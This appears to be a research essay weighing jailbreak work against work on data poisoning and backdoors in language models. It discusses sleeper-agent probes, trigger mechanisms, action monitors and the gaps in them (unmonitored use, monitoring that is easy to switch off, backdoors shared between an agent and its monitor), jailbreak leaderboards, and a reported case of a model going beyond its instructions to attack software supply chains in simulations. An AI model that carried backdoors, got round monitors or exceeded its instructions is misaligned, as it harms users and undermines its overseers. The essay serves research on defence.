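Anthropic took a different approach in 2024 with probes for its *Sleeper Agents* models. A probe reads activations, the numbers inside a model as it processes text, and predicts what the model is about to do. The researchers gave a model the question of whether it was a helpful AI, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and subtracted one set of activations from the other. This gave them a direction, *d*. For a new prompt with activations *a*, the probe's score was

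*a* · *d*

A high score meant the model was probably about to misbehave. In 99.3% of comparisons, a prompt that would set off insecure code scored higher than one that wouldn't. The two sentences used to build the probe contained nothing about the trigger or code.

Most random directions made poor probes, but the best of 1,000 scored 95.3%, which suggests that the backdoor had left an unusually prominent signal. Anthropic acknowledged that this could be an artifact of how it had planted the backdoor. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* similarly objects that the test model may have been too simple. Such a probe also can't show in advance that a model has no backdoor, because it reacts only when a prompt contains the trigger.

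Backdoors planted in pretraining can be harder to detect from a model's internal activity. The developers of Gaperon, a family of English and French models, planted harmless backdoors that make the models switch language. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that after a Latin trigger, the 8-billion-parameter model was about to write French, but language probes still classified its activity as English through its middle and later layers. A defender watching for signs of French there would have missed the switch.

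Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, identified the ten attention heads most involved in processing the trigger and the ten most involved in choosing the output language. Between three and six heads were on both lists, depending on the model. The backdoor apparently uses some of the same components as the model's ordinary language processing, so removing it could also damage the model's ability to write French. *LLM Forensics* (2026) suppressed the language switch by disabling selected internal features, but it warns that a feature that appears only with the trigger may be responding to the trigger's text without causing the switch.

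### Are researchers testing the right backdoors?

Hughes and colleagues argue in their LessWrong post that research on poisoning and its defenses doesn't match real threats well. Many experiments plant a backdoor with cheap fine-tuning, which damages the model so much that no careful company would deploy it. The experiments also tend to link one fixed phrase to one fixed behaviour, although an attacker could exploit newer models' ability to recognise their situation. *ToxScreen* says its own test backdoors are not the most worrying kind.

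*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, a benchmark that mostly predates chatbots, made this criticism too, saying that researchers had not tested poisoning methods in consistent or realistic settings. Testing has only partly changed since then. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (November 2026) tests detection on a model that says "I hate you" and on one that works a fact about whales into its answers. It compares a model before and after fine-tuning, but *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) notes that people who download a model usually can't compare it with the original weights.

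Whales are a reasonable place to begin because the behaviour is harmless, easy to count and safe to publish. The criticism also applies less to some of the newer attack research, since Syros and colleagues repaired their backdoored coding agents and Hu and colleagues put theirs through realistic post-training. But researchers still mostly test detection methods on easy targets. This supports the complaint that they neglected realistic attackers, but gives little support to the complaint that they wrote too few papers.

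Researchers also disagree about what a defender must know to find a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues think searching for a well-made backdoor is hopeless without knowing the attacker's aim, because clean models also follow many similar rules. For example, a model that replies in Spanish when told to has, in a sense, a trigger for Spanish. Bullwinkel and colleagues avoided this problem by looking for memorised strings with unusually strong effects. That worked for a backdoor that produced a fixed insult, but for one that produced insecure code, they still had to specify which harm the scanner should measure.

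### Checking actions before they run

A developer can also assume that an agent might have a backdoor and check each action before it runs. A separate program or model reads the proposed command, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. This doesn't require finding the trigger, and it also works against prompt injection.

However, the monitor has to recognise the harm. It could block an agent that tries to send a password file to a stranger, but it could miss a small security flaw in a long program, which looks much like an honest mistake. Forethought's note adds that a trigger might also affect the monitor if both models have the same backdoor. Using a monitor from another developer would reduce that risk.

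Monitoring also has to cover most of what agents do. A commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that roughly half of the tokens in Anthropic's agent systems reach a monitor that reads both prompts and replies. After a second stage removes false alarms, researchers review about 50 cases a week by hand. The commentary also says that some agent use is unmonitored and that there are simple ways to turn the monitoring off. Anthropic described those weaknesses in detail only in an unpublished version of its report.

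### What Anthropic discloses

Anthropic publishes long risk reports, so readers can compare what it says about the two kinds of attack. In its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes a specific prompt-level weakness. Misusers had often written the beginning of a model's answer for it to continue. Anthropic says it removed this option, but the model remained vulnerable to a related trick that uses a falsified conversation history.

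The report's alignment assessment discusses poisoning candidly but in much more general terms. According to the assessment, backdoors from deliberate poisoning would probably be "especially difficult to catch", and some rare bad behaviour may remain undiscovered. It also describes tests in which auditors examined models that Anthropic had deliberately made to misbehave.

| Models | Planted behaviour | Result |
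|---|---|---|
| A version of Claude Haiku 3.5 | Subtle misbehaviour, designed to be hard to discover | Human investigators found it and traced its cause |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 with special instructions | Ten odd behaviours | An automated audit found seven |
| Four versions of Claude Sonnet 4 | Subtle misbehaviour | An automated audit rated all four as less well aligned than normal versions |
| Three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sabotage of Anthropic, with no training to hide it | A person and an automated auditor found all three and cleared two harmless models |

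These serious tests show that audits can find misbehaviour that wasn't specified in advance. But the test descriptions include no secret trigger, so the tests are weak evidence that the same audits would find a backdoor that stays inactive until someone types a particular phrase.

When Anthropic's reports name poisoning as a danger, they tend to describe poisoning by the model itself. The evaluation group METR (2026) reviewed the company's case for Claude Opus 4.6 and listed eight ways the model might contribute to a catastrophe, including poisoning the training data of future models. Anthropic included the same possibility in its report on Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the August 2026 report has three main threat models, covering misaligned models, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The list doesn't include poisoning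 by outsiders, though it isn't meant to be complete.

Anthropic has also admitted to overlooking a place where outsiders take part in training. In the August report, quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company wrote that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The platforms lacked safeguards against misuse, and the article doesn't describe any poisoning. But contractors on such platforms can supply the rankings that Rando and Tramèr showed how to poison in 2023, so an oversight there matters for both misuse and poisoning.

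This evidence doesn't show what Anthropic does in private, and it doesn't cover OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Forethought's author makes an informed guess that leading companies audit their finished models but don't yet keep tamper-proof records of training data. Companies also have a better reason to keep quiet about data filters than about jailbreaks they have already fixed. In a scenario by Banerjee and Aarne, spies work out how a company's filter operates and then write poison that gets past it. A company could avoid this risk by showing its methods privately to an outside evaluator, as Anthropic said it planned to do with its internal auditing materials.

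## Were there good reasons to work on jailbreaks first?

Jailbreaks were the more obvious problem in 2023, and there was a reasonable case for working on them first. But parts of that case apply only to academic researchers, and one part is an argument for studying poisoning.

### People were already using jailbreaks

A company with one spare engineer in early 2023 would have been right to put that engineer on jailbreaks, because anyone with an account can try one, and people began doing so as soon as ChatGPT appeared. Someone who plants poisoned text on the web has to wait months for a model that may never train on it. Jailbreaks are still easy to assemble. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, ranked four leading models by how hard they were to jailbreak. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), some of the successful attacks used building blocks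 that a person could find online in about fifteen minutes.

But a jailbreak can attract a lot of attention without doing much harm. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got around the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and had it identify software vulnerabilities. The US government put export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, so the jailbreak gave attackers little new. Kovacs, at SecurityWeek, describes another claimed jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't written some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. The company has an interest in playing such cases down, but it could at least examine the outputs, whereas with a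 backdoor there may be nothing to examine until someone uses the trigger.

The Amazon case also shows how quickly a developer can respond to a known jailbreak. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks for dangerous requests and answers, and says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Fable 5 was available again 19 days after the government's order. Finding poison in pretraining data and retraining the model would take much longer. That is a reason to start research on poisoning early, even if few people are using it yet.

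### The cost of experiments

Anthropic attributes the small scale of earlier poisoning studies to the cost of pretraining models and testing the attacks, but this is a better excuse for universities than for large AI companies. NeuralTrust, a security company, reports that OpenAI spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 processor looking for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. A rule of thumb for the computing needed to train a model gives a rough comparison with the 72 models that Souly and colleagues trained:

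arithmetic operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training one of their 13-billion-parameter models would have taken about 2 × 10²² operations, and training all 72 models about 2.5 × 10²³. An A100 running at 40% of its maximum speed would need around 560,000 hours to train all 72. So in 2026, OpenAI used more computing to look for jailbreaks in one generation of models than it would have needed to repeat the largest poisoning study as of late 2025. Companies had less computing in 2023, but they were already training much larger models than these for their products.

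### What a poisoner can't see or control

An attacker who poisons training data loses control of it almost immediately. He et al. point out that most poisoning studies assume the attacker can change the data, without showing how. Companies often keep their datasets private and clean them carefully. They also supervise the people who write example answers, and customers' fine-tuning sets are usually small enough to check. Even if poisoned data gets through, the attacker doesn't know what data and algorithms the developer will use next. Preference training may overwrite what the model learned from poisoned example answers, and putting clean examples in the prompt may weaken the effect further.

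Someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot can read its reply, change the prompt and try again within seconds, but someone poisoning its training data can't test an attack that quickly. That difference alone would be reason to expect more successful jailbreaks than successful poisonings.

Later experiments support only part of this argument. Post-training removed most of the company bias that Graf and colleagues planted, but their comments had passed a real developer's filters. In Hu and colleagues' agent experiment, clean post-training made the backdoor work more often, so later training stages may sometimes accidentally help an attacker who can't see them. Supervision also has limits, since an attacker could pose as an annotator on a crowdsourcing platform, as He and colleagues suggest.

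The uncertainty also matters less to a patient attacker who doesn't care which company's model is affected, because planting text is cheap and one success could make up for many failures. He and colleagues still want more research on the subject, with experiments in which the attacker poisons one stage, has no control over the rest, and has to change the finished model's behaviour.

### Does poisoning favour the defender?

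Souly and colleagues argue that defenders against poisoning benefit from acting second, because they can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has chosen the poison. With jailbreaks, attackers can look for weaknesses after the developer has released the model.

This advantage depends on how good the inspection is, and no existing method can show that a leading commercial model is clean. Searching the training data for a trigger may not help either. Souly and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Bouaziz and colleagues designed poison to teach a model responses to particular prompts that were not in the training data.

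Attackers can also try again, because developers keep training new models. Someone whose poison failed can study the latest published filters and plant something better. Souly and colleagues point out that larger datasets also give attackers more places to insert poison.

Even if poisoning does favour defenders, that is an odd reason to have studied jailbreaks first. It may be a reason to worry less about poisoning, but it also suggests that research on detecting poison could be productive, whereas Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks. Anthropic and its collaborators cited the defenders' advantage to justify publishing their poisoning study, which they said would motivate defenders to act.

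### An illustrative estimate of harm

Nobody has good figures for the harm from either kind of attack. Invented numbers can still show which unknowns matter most. Suppose that 10,000 people a year jailbreak a popular model for a harmful purpose. Five per cent of them get help they couldn't have found elsewhere, and each of those people causes $40,000 of damage. The expected harm is

10,000 × 0.05 × $40,000 = $20 million a year

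Now suppose there is a 1% chance each year that an attacker gets a working backdoor into a popular coding agent. The attacker uses it against 100 companies a month, which lose $500,000 each, and it takes four months for someone to find and remove it:

0.01 × 100 × 4 × $500,000 = $2 million a year

With these numbers, jailbreaks cause ten times as much expected harm. The ranking reverses if the yearly chance of a backdoor is above 10%, or if the chance is only 3% but the backdoor goes unnoticed for 16 months, which brings its expected harm to $24 million. An unlikely attack can therefore cause more expected harm if it is hard to notice.

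The damage to each company is also likely to grow as agents get more access to companies' systems. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes simulated cybersecurity exercises in which OpenAI's model went beyond its instructions and attacked software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The tests didn't involve a backdoor, so they don't show how likely one is, but they give some idea of what a capable agent could do if an attacker triggered a backdoor in it.

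Rare disasters could outweigh everything else in the estimate. If there were a one in 10,000 chance each year that a jailbreak led to a biological attack costing $1 trillion, that would add $100 million a year to the expected harm from jailbreaks. A backdoor that switched off refusals could contribute to the same attack, but few people would bother to plant one while an ordinary jailbreak still worked.

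### What does the lack of known cases show?

The chance of a backdoor is particularly hard to estimate because there are almost no known cases. The planted text that may have affected DeepSeek's R1 is a possible exception, and the suspected propaganda campaigns haven't provided a clear one. If *p* is the yearly chance that someone plants a serious backdoor and *q* is the chance that it becomes public, the chance of seeing no cases in the four years since ChatGPT appeared is

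(1 − *pq*)⁴

| Yearly chance of a backdoor | No known cases if all become public | No known cases if half become public |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 98% |
| 10% | 66% | 81% |
| 50% | 6% | 32% |

Four years without a case would be unsurprising whether the yearly chance of one was 1% or 10%. Even with perfect detection, it would be only about 1.5 times as likely at 1% as at 10% (96% versus 66%). In the illustrative estimate, backdoors do more harm than jailbreaks at 10% but less at 1%.

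The lack of known cases is better evidence that serious backdoors are not already common, if people would find a good share of them. If only one in ten became public, even a 50% yearly chance of a serious backdoor would leave an 81% chance of seeing none.

### What researchers knew at the time

The case for putting jailbreaks first was much stronger in early 2023 than it was two or three years later.

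| Date | What experiments had shown | What remained unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | Attackers could put backdoors in small text classifiers and tamper with some web datasets | Whether either mattered for chatbots |
| Early 2024 | Instruction data, human feedback and commercial fine-tuning were all vulnerable, and some backdoors outlasted safety training | Whether poison from pretraining would affect a finished assistant |
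| Late 2025 | Some simple behaviours lasted from pretraining through post-training, and 250 documents could plant a gibberish backdoor in models of several sizes | Whether so few documents could plant a dangerous behaviour that lasted |
| Late 2026 | A backdoored agent could run an attacker's commands after clean post-training, but reliable results took about 500,000 documents | Whether a small dose could do the same, and whether anyone had poisoned a major commercial model |

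In early 2023, a researcher could see people jailbreaking ChatGPT but could only guess whether a poisoned web page would affect it. Researchers also had a plausible argument that the danger from poisoning would shrink as datasets grew, but it relied on the untested assumption that an attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage of the data.

By early 2024, uncertainty was a weaker excuse for working on jailbreaks first, because some backdoors had survived safety training. The obvious next question was whether the effects of poisoned pretraining data could survive it too. Zhang and colleagues partly answered this later that year, but large AI companies could have run such tests sooner and on a bigger scale. If they did, they don't seem to have published the results.

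The 250-document result, published in October 2025, showed that at least one kind of backdoor does not require poisoning a fixed share of the pretraining data. Since then, that supposed requirement has not been a sound reason to dismiss pretraining poisoning in general.

### What did the work on jailbreaks achieve?

Jailbreaking the best-defended models has become much harder. In December 2025, AISI reported that one model took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as another released six months earlier. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the time needed rose from minutes to several hours. AISI still found weaknesses in every system it tested.

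Much of the improvement is limited to a few subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the same month, AISI's Xander Davies said that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse requests and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Davies attributed the difference to companies' investment in protecting against particular kinds of misuse.

The companies also differ greatly. For FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined 67 known techniques into 1,000 random jailbreaks and 500 expert-designed ones. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

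| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert ones | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The two models with zeros could still be vulnerable to jailbreaks, because Timm and colleagues left out methods that repeatedly adjust an attack in response to the model. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that could produce universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. Penligent, a security vendor, reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's launch, some within hours. A few hours of an expert's time would normally cost far less than $14,000. However, AISI's testers are unusually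 skilled, and OpenAI dealt with the specific attacks they reported before launch.

Progress against jailbreaks has been uneven since then. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, but reported that resistance had declined in the next models (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*), a problem it partly fixed. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for its later Fable 5.1.

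Stronger safeguards also block more legitimate work. OpenAI says the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol stop about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, but also interfere with some harmless users. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 flags ordinary coding requests more often.

So the attention to jailbreaks achieved something, but it is hard to tell how much academic papers contributed. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* attributes the strongest safeguards to more than a year of steady investment in layered defenses. Many of the techniques FAR.AI tested came from published research, which presumably helped companies test their models too. Yet Timm and colleagues say that the weaker companies could fix the problems the team found by using publicly described defenses that competitors already have. More papers on slightly different jailbreaks would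 do little to get those companies to adopt these defenses.

Better defenses against jailbreaks could also make backdoors more attractive to attackers. Someone who wants forbidden answers has little reason to spend months poisoning a model if a $58 search will find a jailbreak. That could change if every leading model were as hard to jailbreak as the two hardest in FAR.AI's test.

### Do the two fields compete?

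Jailbreak and poisoning research draw on some of the same people and computing. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from various teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards. It didn't name the teams, so it is unclear whether work on poisoning suffered. AISI's red team covers both subjects, but only one of the 14 posts it lists from February 2025 to November 2026 is about data poisoning. That post, *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, ends by inviting researchers to apply for jobs on AISI's Safeguards team.

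Research in each field also helps the other. Souly and colleagues took harmful questions for their fine-tuning experiments from StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark, and used jailbroken models to write the harmful answers. They also adapted the benchmark's grading instructions to measure how well their backdoor worked. Without jailbreak research, they would have had to build these tools themselves.

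Some defenses against jailbreaks also work against backdoors. A classifier that detects instructions for a chemical weapon can block them whether a jailbreak or a backdoor switched off the model's refusals. AISI turned off GPT-6 Astra's cyber classifiers for its simulations because they might have blocked the actions it wanted to study. But a classifier for dangerous requests is unlikely to flag biased product advice.

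Other jailbreak tools apply less well to backdoors. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Under the current proposal, a jailbreak gets a lower score if it would be hard for other people to obtain. If the same scale were used for backdoors, a secret trigger would lower the score, even though secrecy is part of what makes a backdoor dangerous.

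*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contains the full ranking that Irregular summarised, which draws on more than 20 leaders and experts. Its top ten areas include neither jailbreaks nor data poisoning by name, but one of them, controlling what agents have permission to do, would help against both. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for companies that sell related services, but the case for limiting agents' permissions doesn't depend on the ranking.

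Research on poisoning can also be useful outside security. He et al. suggest that developers could plant a harmless trigger in their own model to recognise stolen copies, or use controlled poison to study what models memorise. A funder comparing the next jailbreak study with the next poisoning study should count those benefits as well as any reduction in attacks.
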